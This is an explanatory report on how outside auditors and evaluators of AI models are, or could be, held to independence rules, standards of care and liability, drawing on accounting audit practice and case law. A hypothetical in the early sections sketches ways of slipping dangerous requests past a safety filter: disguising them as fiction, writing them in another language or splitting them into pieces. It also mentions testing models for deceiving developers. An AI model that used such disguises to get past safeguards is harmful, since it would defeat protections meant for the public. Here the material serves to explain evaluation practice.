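# Professional liability, independence rules and standards of care for AI auditors and model evaluators

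## Who checks AI companies from outside, and what stands behind their word?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on AI safety that President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. In it the companies promise to put four layers of checks around their most capable AI models. For one of those layers they must bring in somebody from outside, an auditor or an evaluator, to see whether their safety controls work. ("Super intelligence" is simply the Trump administration's official name for artificial intelligence.)

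Outside checking has a long history in finance. When a company sells shares to the American public, an accounting firm has to audit its accounts and sign an opinion, a formal conclusion in wording set by a professional standard. The firm must follow rules about its ties to the client and written standards for the work. It can be sued, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects its files and can punish it. Outside checking of AI models is much newer. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models and publish their findings, often with great technical skill, but no equivalent regime stands behind their reports.

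Here, an auditor checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others may rely on. A model evaluator tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards and reports the results. Under the Accord, a company can hire either one to keep its promise.

### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's December list has SpaceX instead of xAI; Musk runs both. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

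*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's commitments, which fit on a single page and have four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, particularly around hacking, biological threats and chemical threats. An internal team checks that those controls work and that problems get fixed. An outside assessor then checks the same things. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers.

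Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The assessor must determine "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests, and it does stop half, the filter is operating as intended. An assessor could therefore give a truthful clean report on a control that most outsiders would consider far too weak.

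Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as the finished job.

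The Accord came without dates. Those followed on 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it (he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that oversees the PCAOB). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

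- By 31 December 2026: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

It is a little odd that the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. A firm that starts work in December may have no settled standards to check the company against. It could help the company write them, but then it would later be auditing against standards it helped write. Stan also points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

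The job description also seems to have changed between September and December. In the later White House wording, reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That is a larger and vaguer task than assessing whether a company's controls operate as intended, and the word "evaluator" no longer appears. Perhaps nobody meant anything by the change, but an accounting firm and a team of machine-learning researchers would interpret the two descriptions very differently, so a contract will have to specify which one applies.

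Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle a conflict of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, which gives Desai a commercial interest in stricter definitions, but the definitions are still missing. Wheeler (2026), writing from outside the industry, makes the related criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers also include no duty to publish the outside assessor's findings and no rule on who pays if the assessor is wrong. Some assessors have themselves begun to ask for rules, as in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies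 for a living* (2026).

### Whom a company could hire or let in

Accounting firms are the most familiar candidates. They mainly give signed opinions on companies' financial statements, but they also examine other things, including computer systems. A common example is the SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a service provider's controls over security and similar matters meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). EY, one of the large firms, has published guidance on the Accord for company directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

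Security assessment and certification firms, such as Schellman and A-LIGN, overlap with the accountants because some of them hold the licence required to issue a SOC 2 report. They also certify organisations against published standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. These certificates mostly show that the right processes exist and that people follow them. Even an accurate certificate may give a customer very little information about what a particular model will do when someone tries to misuse it.

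Specialist evaluators test the models themselves. METR, a non-profit in California, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or covertly pursue goals. Others concentrate on biology or hacking. Their findings appear in technical reports or in the document a developer publishes with a new model, and no professional standard prescribes the wording.

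The government institutes do similar testing with public money. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Developers give them access to models, sometimes before release. The institutes share their findings with the developer and publish some of them.

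No group on this list is clearly able to do the whole job. Desai seems about right that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack, that assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. The AICPA and a company called AIUC, for example, now try to combine the two by offering a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC's own certificate, which involves technical tests of AI agents and a retest every quarter. The retests are frequent because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem that also worries Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

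### An opinion and a test report

Suppose a developer tells its customers that a safeguard on its chatbot blocks requests for help in making chemical weapons. The safeguard is a second, smaller AI model that screens each request and draft answer and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A start-up builds a chemistry tutor on the chatbot because it believes the developer's claim, and an insurer sells the start-up a policy for the same reason. Both are relying parties, meaning that they act on an assessment they did not make.

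An auditor would first set criteria for testing the developer's claim, including which version of the chatbot it covers, over what period, and what counts as blocking. The auditor would then review design documents, logs and records of changes, test a sample of requests, and sign a conclusion they are answerable for, such as "In our opinion, the safeguard operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June."

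An evaluator would more likely begin by attacking the chatbot. Suppose the evaluator writes 1,000 dangerous requests, some plain and others disguised (as a scene from a novel, a question in Welsh, or a task split into ten harmless-looking pieces), and reports that 12 got a useful answer. The evaluator doesn't have to draw any conclusion about the developer's claim. Readers must decide whether 12 in 1,000 still counts as "blocks", given that a determined attacker needs only one request to work, and must guess what would have happened with cleverer disguises.

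If the safeguard had many weaknesses in the spring, the auditor's opinion was wrong, whether or not anyone was to blame. The evaluator's report, by contrast, is wrong only if it gives the wrong count or describes the tests inaccurately. An accurate report can still leave the start-up with a false belief. Desai writes that this happens in practice when an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, and customers take the limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

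In practice, opinions and test reports overlap. Evaluators sometimes state overall conclusions about risk, and an auditor's report may describe individual tests at length. Still, the distinction helps in reading the Accord. Whether controls are "operating as intended" is the sort of question an auditor's opinion addresses, but many of the people who best know how to break a safeguard are used to writing test reports.

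### Independence, standard of care and liability

Neither document is much use unless the reader has some reason to believe it. One reason is independence, meaning that the assessor has no financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias its judgement or appear to. In the chemical-weapons example, an independent assessor owns no stake in the developer, did not help design the safeguard, earns the same fee whatever it finds, and can report the 12 failures even if the developer would prefer it didn't. Without independence, the assessor might have built the filter it is testing, or the developer might have persuaded it not to try disguised requests, and the insurer would have no way to tell whether the result was right.

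Evaluators have proposed a minimum of their own. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside teams that work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also want evaluation organisations to stay out of AI companies' ownership and governance, do no other significant business with them, and take no reward that depends on the findings. Their independence condition would still allow a flat fee from the developer. This is the client-pays model, in which the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, and it is also how financial audit normally works. (Evaluators vary in whether they take such money at all.)

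An independent assessor can still be incompetent. An honest one might try 50 undisguised requests in English, see the safeguard stop them all, and announce that it works. Calling that careless requires a standard of care, which is the quality of work that the law or a profession expects. If written rules required anyone testing such a safeguard to include disguised requests and several languages, record every attempt and have a second expert review the results, the start-up could compare the assessor's work with the rules. Without such rules, the assessor can reply that 50 requests seemed reasonable at the time, which is hard to disprove. An assessor who follows all the rules may still miss a new kind of attack, and would then be wrong but not negligent.

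Liability concerns what happens after a failure. Suppose the safeguard fails and the start-up has to withdraw its chemistry tutor, losing a year's revenue. The developer hired the assessor and can sue under their contract, but the start-up has no such contract. In a negligence claim, it would have to show that the assessor owed it a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards this particular person), that the work fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused its loss. When the careless act is giving information that someone else relied on, lawyers call the claim negligent misrepresentation. If the start-up wins, the assessor pays, and an assessor who knew this could happen had good reason to try the Welsh questions. If no court would recognise a duty of care, the start-up bears the loss and the assessor risks only its reputation.

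That last risk matters, because people soon stop reading reports from an evaluator with a bad reputation. But an evaluator's reputation suffers only after people discover its error, and a safeguard can fail for a long time before anyone outside the company notices.

More liability can make evaluators less forthcoming. The evaluator who found 12 failures in 1,000 may also have a view on whether the safeguard is good enough, which is probably the most useful thing it could tell the insurer. If stating that view could cost the evaluator its entire budget, it may well publish only the count.

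## What standards and independence rules bind an accounting firm?

An accounting firm that audits a public company must give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, or state that it is unable to give one. It cannot publish a count and leave the judgement to its readers. This requirement is in the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out the general duties of anyone who audits a company on the American stock market. Several dozen narrower standards cover particular stages of the work.

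### An audit from start to finish

Auditing standard AS 2610 requires a firm to question the previous auditor before agreeing to audit a company whose shares trade in New York. The firm must ask why the relationship ended, whether the managers seemed honest, and whether they had disagreed with the auditor about the accounts. A firm that accepts the work without asking has breached the standard before the audit begins.

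The firm then checks its independence by searching for shares, loans, jobs and consulting contracts that connect it to the client. PCAOB Rule 3526 requires it to describe any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence in writing to the client's audit committee, the directors who hire and oversee the auditor. The firm isn't independent if the lead partner's husband owns even a hundred shares in the bicycle maker.

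AS 2101 covers audit planning. The firm works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and how large an error would matter to an investor. For a bicycle maker, the main risk may be unsold stock, because managers can inflate profits by claiming to own bicycles that don't exist. The audit plan should therefore include a warehouse visit to check the stock.

AS 1105 requires an auditor to obtain enough evidence, and the evidence must be relevant and reliable. Reliable evidence is usually evidence that the auditor obtained directly or from someone outside the company. For example, counting a company's bicycles provides better evidence than reading the company's spreadsheet of them. An auditor who relies only on the spreadsheet has broken the standard, even if the spreadsheet turns out to be correct.

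The documentation standard, AS 1215, requires a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job follow the work through to its conclusions. The firm has 14 days after releasing its report to complete the file and must keep it for seven years. It can add papers later if it records who added them, when and why, but it can't remove any.

Under AS 1220, a second partner (or someone of similar standing) from outside the team must review the main judgements. The firm may not release its opinion until this person approves.

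BF Borgers, a Colorado firm with many small public clients, broke several of these rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2024 that the firm's staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates, recorded planning meetings that never happened, and claimed approvals that no second reviewer had given. The firm paid $12 million, its owner paid $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it.

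Finally, the firm signs its opinion. AS 3101 sets the form of a clean opinion, and AS 3105 covers the alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. In an adverse opinion, it rejects them, and in a disclaimer, it states that it couldn't get enough evidence to decide. If the auditor never saw half of the bicycles, and those bicycles matter to the total, it may not sign a clean opinion and disclose in an appendix that it didn't see them.

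### What careful work means

Through all these stages the auditor owes "due professional care", which AS 1000 defines as acting with reasonable care and diligence, exercising professional scepticism, acting with integrity, and complying with the applicable professional and legal requirements. "Reasonable care" would be vague on its own, as it was for the AI assessor who thought 50 requests seemed reasonable. The requirement to comply with professional and legal requirements makes it specific, so an inspector who wants to show that an auditor was careless can usually point to a numbered paragraph that the auditor didn't follow.

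Professional scepticism means having a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Suppose a warehouse manager says that some sealed boxes contain bicycles. The auditor should assume neither that he is honest nor that he is lying, and should open some of the boxes. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider their own biases, such as wanting to finish on time.

Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty, so an auditor can follow the standards and still miss a clever fraud. An earlier PCAOB standard, *AS 1015*, quoted the nineteenth-century judge Thomas Cooley, who wrote that a professional "undertakes for good faith and integrity, but not for infallibility". AS 1015 lasted 21 years, although the board had adopted it from the AICPA in 2003 as one of a group of interim standards, according to the notice of their replacement in the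 Federal Register (2024).

Cooley also wrote that the professional is liable to "his employer". AS 1000 instead opens with a duty to protect investors that goes beyond the auditor's relationship with the client, although the courts decide whether an investor can sue over a breach. Some auditors seem to prefer the older emphasis. In a 2022 statement, *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, SEC staff complained that auditors discussing fraud tend to begin with the limits of their responsibility, and worried that this weakens their scepticism.

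### An opinion about something other than accounts

The PCAOB's audit standards cover financial statements and the controls behind them. In the United States, an accountant who gives an opinion on a chatbot's safeguard normally works under the AICPA's attestation standards instead. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and AT-C 205 adds requirements for an examination in which the company makes a written claim and the accountant then gives an opinion on it. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains that a SOC 2 examination takes this form. In many other countries, the accountant would use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

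Before any testing starts, both sets of standards require the accountant to be competent for the job and to check that the criteria are suitable. Criteria are suitable, roughly, if two qualified people who applied them would reach similar conclusions. "The safeguard is robust" fails this requirement, while "The safeguard blocks at least 99% of requests in the following test set" might meet it, though somebody would still have to defend the choice of test set. An accountant who lacks the skills to test a chatbot by attacking it may use a specialist, but remains responsible for the opinion.

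As in a financial audit, the accountant must plan the work, gather sufficient evidence, document it, and modify the opinion if the evidence is bad or missing. ISAE 3000 also requires the firm to follow the international ethics code and quality management standards, or rules at least as demanding. It allows two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the accountant states that the claim is fairly stated. Limited assurance takes less work, and the accountant says only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim was wrong. A customer who reads the report quickly could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

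Under AT-C 215, an accountant can also carry out procedures that the client has agreed to and report the findings without an opinion. A report that a model gave useful answers to 12 of 1,000 dangerous requests would fit this standard quite well. The accountant would still have to describe the tests precisely, keep records and, under the AICPA's ethics code, be independent. So evaluators bound by professional rules would not necessarily have to write opinions.

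These standards contain nothing specific to testing AI. AT-C 205, for example, doesn't mention disguised requests or requests in Welsh. An inspector could argue that a firm that tried only plain English lacked sufficient evidence, but would have to rely on the standard's general language and on expert opinion about good testing. If the firm had been checking warehouse stock instead, the inspector could cite a much more specific standard and decades of practice in counting stock.

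SOC 2 has its own criteria, the Trust Services Criteria. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to a comment letter to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA. A chatbot could do well on all five and still explain how to make a nerve agent. The AICPA has proposed an update to the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The AICPA is also revising the attestation standards. Its drafts of those drew 23 responses, and Bright Defense noted in August that firms had no new requirements to apply yet.

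### Licences, inspection and punishment

U.S. states license accountants and can revoke their licences. To audit public companies, a firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and gave it the power to register firms, set standards, inspect audits and discipline offenders.

Inspectors visit every year if a firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. They read the files of selected audits and question the teams. The public part of their report describes audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Criticisms of the firm's wider quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

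Inspections matter enough to firms that staff at KPMG cheated on them. They obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine and revised some of the files in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this. The PCAOB can also fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing public companies, or cancel a firm's registration, which would end the firm's work auditing those companies. Its largest fine so far is probably the $25 million that KPMG's Dutch firm paid in 2024 after hundreds of staff had shared answers to training exams.

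The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision, so the board still has its powers in late 2026. In June, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp inspections and a recent standard on firms' quality controls (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A 12-member council on modernising inspections followed in July (Bramwell 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*).

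Some of the changes would loosen the regime. The board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it also invited the public to comment on its agenda for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). Because the PCAOB is changing, people who propose "a PCAOB for AI" should probably specify which version they mean.

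*PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board created five new enforcement units in November, including one named "super intelligence". That unit presumably deals with AI as it comes up in audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers, because the board's legal remit is still limited to those audits. If a large accounting firm signs a separate opinion on a chatbot's safeguard, PCAOB inspectors have no general right to examine that file.

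SOC 2 reports carry real professional duties, but they get much less outside inspection than an audit of a public company's accounts. Firms that do attestation work generally undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their files every three years. The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer. State boards and the AICPA can discipline offenders, but often act only after someone complains. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has issued guidance to help peer reviewers spot problems in SOC 2 work. The AICPA also says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

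### Enron and the rules on outside ties

Most of the American independence rules are easier to understand with Enron in mind. The Houston energy company collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. The public could see these figures because an SEC rule, effective from February 2001, required companies to disclose their auditors' other work.

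Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work during the 1990s, so it was checking controls that its own people helped to run. Its staff regularly left for jobs at Enron. When Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's technical standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Andersen kept Enron as a client after a February 2001 meeting where partners discussed whether to do so and noted that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year.

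After the SEC began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted these ties. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* now make it unlawful for a firm to sell certain services to a client while auditing it, including bookkeeping, valuations, management functions, outsourced internal audit and the design of financial information systems. Other services need the audit committee's approval in advance. The U.S. Code's *Auditor Independence* chapter also makes it unlawful for a firm to issue the audit report if it has broken these limits.

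The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years in a row, and the SEC (2003) set a limit of seven years for certain other partners. If a member of the audit team joins the client in a senior financial role, such as chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. This restriction gives the firm a reason to watch where its staff go.

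Under these rules, Andersen could not have taken on Enron's internal audit work and would have lost some of the $27 million in other fees, though part of that money paid for tax and similar work that is still legal with approval. Partner rotation would have helped less. David Duncan became lead partner in 1997, so a five-year limit would have let him sign every set of accounts up to the collapse. The one-year pause would not have applied to Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, because he had left Andersen years earlier. The rules also don't restrict the $25 million audit fee. The client still pays the auditor, although the audit committee now does the hiring.

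The specific bans rest on a general test. The SEC's *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), better known as Rule 2-01, requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. A firm fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't judge impartially. The SEC considers in particular whether a relationship creates a shared or conflicting interest between the firm and its client, or has the firm audit its own work, act as management, or advocate for the client.

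In 2019 PwC paid more than $7.9 million to settle SEC charges that it had violated auditor independence rules. The SEC alleged that PwC had, among other things, helped design and implement software connected to an audit client's financial reporting and made decisions that belonged to the client's managers. PwC neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Threats, safeguards and the 15% threshold

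The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes an international ethics code that relies more on judgement. An accountant looks for five kinds of threat: self-interest (the firm gains from a particular answer), self-review (it checks its own work), advocacy (it promotes the client), familiarity (it has grown too close to the client) and intimidation (the client can pressure it). For each threat, the accountant asks whether an informed outsider would find it acceptable. If not, the accountant has to remove the cause, apply a safeguard such as a review by someone uninvolved, or turn down the work. The code also bans some arrangements outright.

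This approach can handle cases that nobody thought to list, which is useful in a field as new as AI. The drawback is that the firm judges the threats to its own independence, and a firm about to lose a large contract may underestimate them.

Fees are one place where the code gives numbers. If one audit client of public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it signs. After five such years it must normally give up the client. Enron would have come nowhere near the limit, since $52 million was only a little over 1% of Andersen's revenue in the United States. The dependence was in Houston, where Enron was a huge share of the office's work and of Duncan's career. (The code does tell firms to consider dependence at the level of an office or partner, but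 sets no percentage for it.)

A firm that specializes in AI could exceed the 15% threshold without doing anything improper. If it worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord and earned the same from each, every client would account for 16.7% of its fees. The 15% rule covers financial audits, while the part of the code on other assurance work requires firms to evaluate fee dependence but gives no figure. Applying the financial rule to AI would mean either raising the threshold or accepting that only large, diversified firms could do the work.

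### A firm that wants to audit its own design

Suppose a consultancy called Marlowe Pike designed the chemical-weapons filter from the earlier example. It wrote the list of forbidden subjects and chose how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. A year later, the developer needs an outside auditor under the Accord, and Marlowe Pike offers to do the audit.

The Accord does nothing to stop it. Desai uses almost the same example and makes only the mild criticism that such a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny".

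If Marlowe Pike is an accounting firm and wants to sign an attestation opinion, the AICPA's ethics code is a much bigger obstacle. Under the code, a firm that accepts responsibility for designing a client's internal controls has taken on a management responsibility and isn't independent. Marlowe Pike might reply that it only gave advice and that the developer's engineers made the decisions. The code leaves some room for this argument if the client had a capable person in charge who evaluated the advice and accepted responsibility for the result. Marlowe Pike's independence could therefore depend on who actually chose the blocking threshold and whether anyone recorded it.

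This is clearly a self-review threat under the international code. Marlowe Pike could assign a separate team, but if the filter was bad, that team would have to report that its colleagues had sold it to the client. It is hard to think of a safeguard that would satisfy an informed outsider, so the firm should decline.

The SEC's rules matter here only if Marlowe Pike also audits the developer's financial statements. The statutory ban on designing systems refers to financial information systems, so it does not cover a chemistry filter, though the ban on management functions or the general test might still apply. If either did, Marlowe Pike would lose its independence for the financial statement audit. The SEC's rules would not themselves forbid it from giving an opinion on the filter, even though the conflict there is much worse.

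If Marlowe Pike were instead a security company with no accountants, none of these rules would bind it. Separate rules would apply if it were an accredited certification body. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes independence and skills requirements for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and the general rules for such bodies bar them from selling management-system consultancy. But accreditation is voluntary in most markets, and the Accord doesn't require it.

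### Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1

Large accounting firms already sell opinions and other assurance on AI. PwC has a service for it. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators* reports that EY has been adapting SOC reports and other attestation work to AI systems. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up) announced a joint offering that attempts to combine accounting rules with technical testing. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

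The SOC 2 half covers a company's general controls, and the certificate, AIUC-1, covers a particular AI agent. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and safety. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to do these audits, says an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

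| | SOC 2 examination | AIUC-1 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who does the work | A licensed accounting firm | An auditor that AIUC has approved, plus AIUC's own testing |
| Rules for the work | AICPA attestation standards | AIUC's scheme |
| Independence rules | AICPA ethics code | AIUC's terms, plus any rules of the auditor's own profession |
| Who checks the assessor | Peer reviewers, state boards and the AICPA | AIUC |

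AIUC appears often in the right-hand column. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company also sells the insurance that its certificate makes available. He compares this to credit rating agencies before 2008, which charged the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that a lax certificate would lose them money when a certified agent caused damage.

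That argument is reasonable, and better than any Andersen could have offered, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC earns commission, some of it contingent, on policies from a partner insurer, and doesn't carry the full risk. If the contingent part shrinks when claims rise, AIUC has some reason to be strict. But it also earns more ordinary commission when it sells more policies, and issuing more certificates helps it do that. This would count as a self-interest threat under the international code. Somebody should evaluate it, but no outside body is responsible for doing so.

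The client also picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser notes. KPMG's certificate, for example, covers one internal agent that interviews the firm's staff to record their expertise, according to CFO Dive. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said the certificate doesn't eliminate risks.

Before AIUC fully approves a new auditor, the auditor must pass a witness audit by completing a real job to AIUC's standards. The approved firms include two large accounting firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, and Schellman, which was the first. Schellman is run by Desai, who called the joint offering promising. Accountants doing AIUC-1 work are still bound by the AICPA code's basic duties of integrity, objectivity and due care, because those apply to any professional service. The full attestation standards apply only if the firm chooses to issue an attestation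 report, perhaps with AIUC-1 as the criteria. AIUC's own testers don't belong to a profession with such duties, and they run the part of the process most likely to catch a filter that fails in Welsh.

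## Who can sue an auditor whose opinion was wrong?

A regulator can fine an accounting firm for breaking professional rules, but the fine rarely helps a reader who lost money by trusting the firm's opinion. That reader usually has to sue, and in most courts will lose if they have no contract with the auditor and the auditor had never heard of them.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that predicts which patients will be ready to go home, so that it can plan beds and staff. The vendor had paid an accounting firm to examine the system, and the hospital's managers read the firm's opinion that the predictions met stated accuracy criteria. The predictions turn out to be poor. The hospital hires agency nurses it doesn't need, then drops the system, losing $3 million in all. By then the vendor is bankrupt. No patient was harmed, so the claim is only for financial loss, and courts are readier to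 find a duty of care when someone is hurt.

### Duty, breach, causation and loss

Duty is the first of the four elements of the hospital's negligence claim. Under the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the judge decides whether the auditor owed a duty, so a case can end without any ruling on the quality of the audit.

Professional standards matter most when a court decides whether the auditor breached its duty of care. In *Bily*, investors in Osborne, an early maker of portable computers, sued its auditor after the company went bankrupt in 1983. Their expert compared the audit with the profession's standards and listed more than 40 deficiencies. For example, a senior auditor had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning Osborne's board about the company's weak controls. His superiors didn't send the warning, and the firm signed a clean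 opinion a month later.

The standards are strong evidence of what counts as careful work, but a jury may consider other evidence too. In *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2012), KPMG complained that the trial judge had let jurors consider KPMG's own training materials. Opponents can therefore use a firm's demanding internal manual as evidence against it. The hospital's expert would have less to rely on, because the attestation standards are so general.

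Causation can be hard to prove. Osborne had reported a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million, and the investors' expert thought the true result was a loss of over $3 million. The California Supreme Court doubted that the truth would have deterred the investors, because they wanted a stake in a fast-growing company that planned to go public within months. The hospital would likewise have to show that it wouldn't have bought the system if it had known the truth, which might be hard if it wanted the system because the neighbouring hospital had one.

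Finally, the hospital must prove its loss. It could claim the price it paid and the nurses' wages, but generally not the savings the vendor promised.

### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

The classic case on duty is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). Fred Stern & Co. borrowed heavily to import rubber. In 1924 its auditor, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million and supplied 32 numbered copies. Touche knew that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders, but not which ones or for what loans.

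Stern was insolvent. One of its employees had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger by hand, and a junior auditor added the figure to his total, meaning to verify it later, but it seems nobody did. Ultramares, a finance company, saw one of the copies, lent Stern money and lost it, then won a jury verdict of $187,576.

Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit negligent, but the court still threw out the negligence verdict. He wrote that upholding it might let one careless slip expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Touche could not know whether its 32 copies would support one small loan or dozens of large ones. Cardozo also worried that the same rule would extend to lawyers who give opinions on bonds, and thought such a large change should come from the legislature.

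In *Ultramares v. Touche*, Judge Cardozo had to explain why the same court had allowed a similar claim nine years earlier. In that case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a seller of beans asked a public weigher to certify their weight and give the buyer a copy. The certified weight was wrong, and the buyer overpaid. The court held the weigher liable because informing that buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction". Touche's audit, by contrast, mainly served Stern, the company it audited, and lenders were incidental readers.

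Under *Ultramares*, a lender could still sue an auditor for fraud if the auditor had expected that lender to see the certificate. An auditor commits fraud by signing an opinion without genuinely believing it, and a jury may infer that lack of belief from very gross negligence. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

New York has since relaxed the rule a little. Under *Credit Alliance* (1985), a reader who has no contract with the auditor can sue if the auditor knew the particular purpose of the report, knew that this reader would rely on it, and did something that linked it to the reader and showed it understood that reliance. Regular meetings with a lender were enough in that case, but a lender's unsolicited phone call was not enough in a later one.

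### Intended readers and foreseeable readers

Many other American courts use section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts can choose to adopt. Under this section, a professional who carelessly gives false information is liable to the people they intend to guide, or know the client intends to guide. These people must belong to a limited group and must lose money in the transaction the information was meant to influence, or in a very similar one.

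In the Restatement's examples, an auditor whose client says it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan may be liable to the lender, even if the client later switches to a different bank. If the auditor and client agree that only one named bank will see the report, other lenders can't sue. And if the auditor only knows that companies often show their accounts to lenders, it isn't liable to those lenders. These limits exist because an auditor should be able to estimate its risk before accepting the job and setting a fee.

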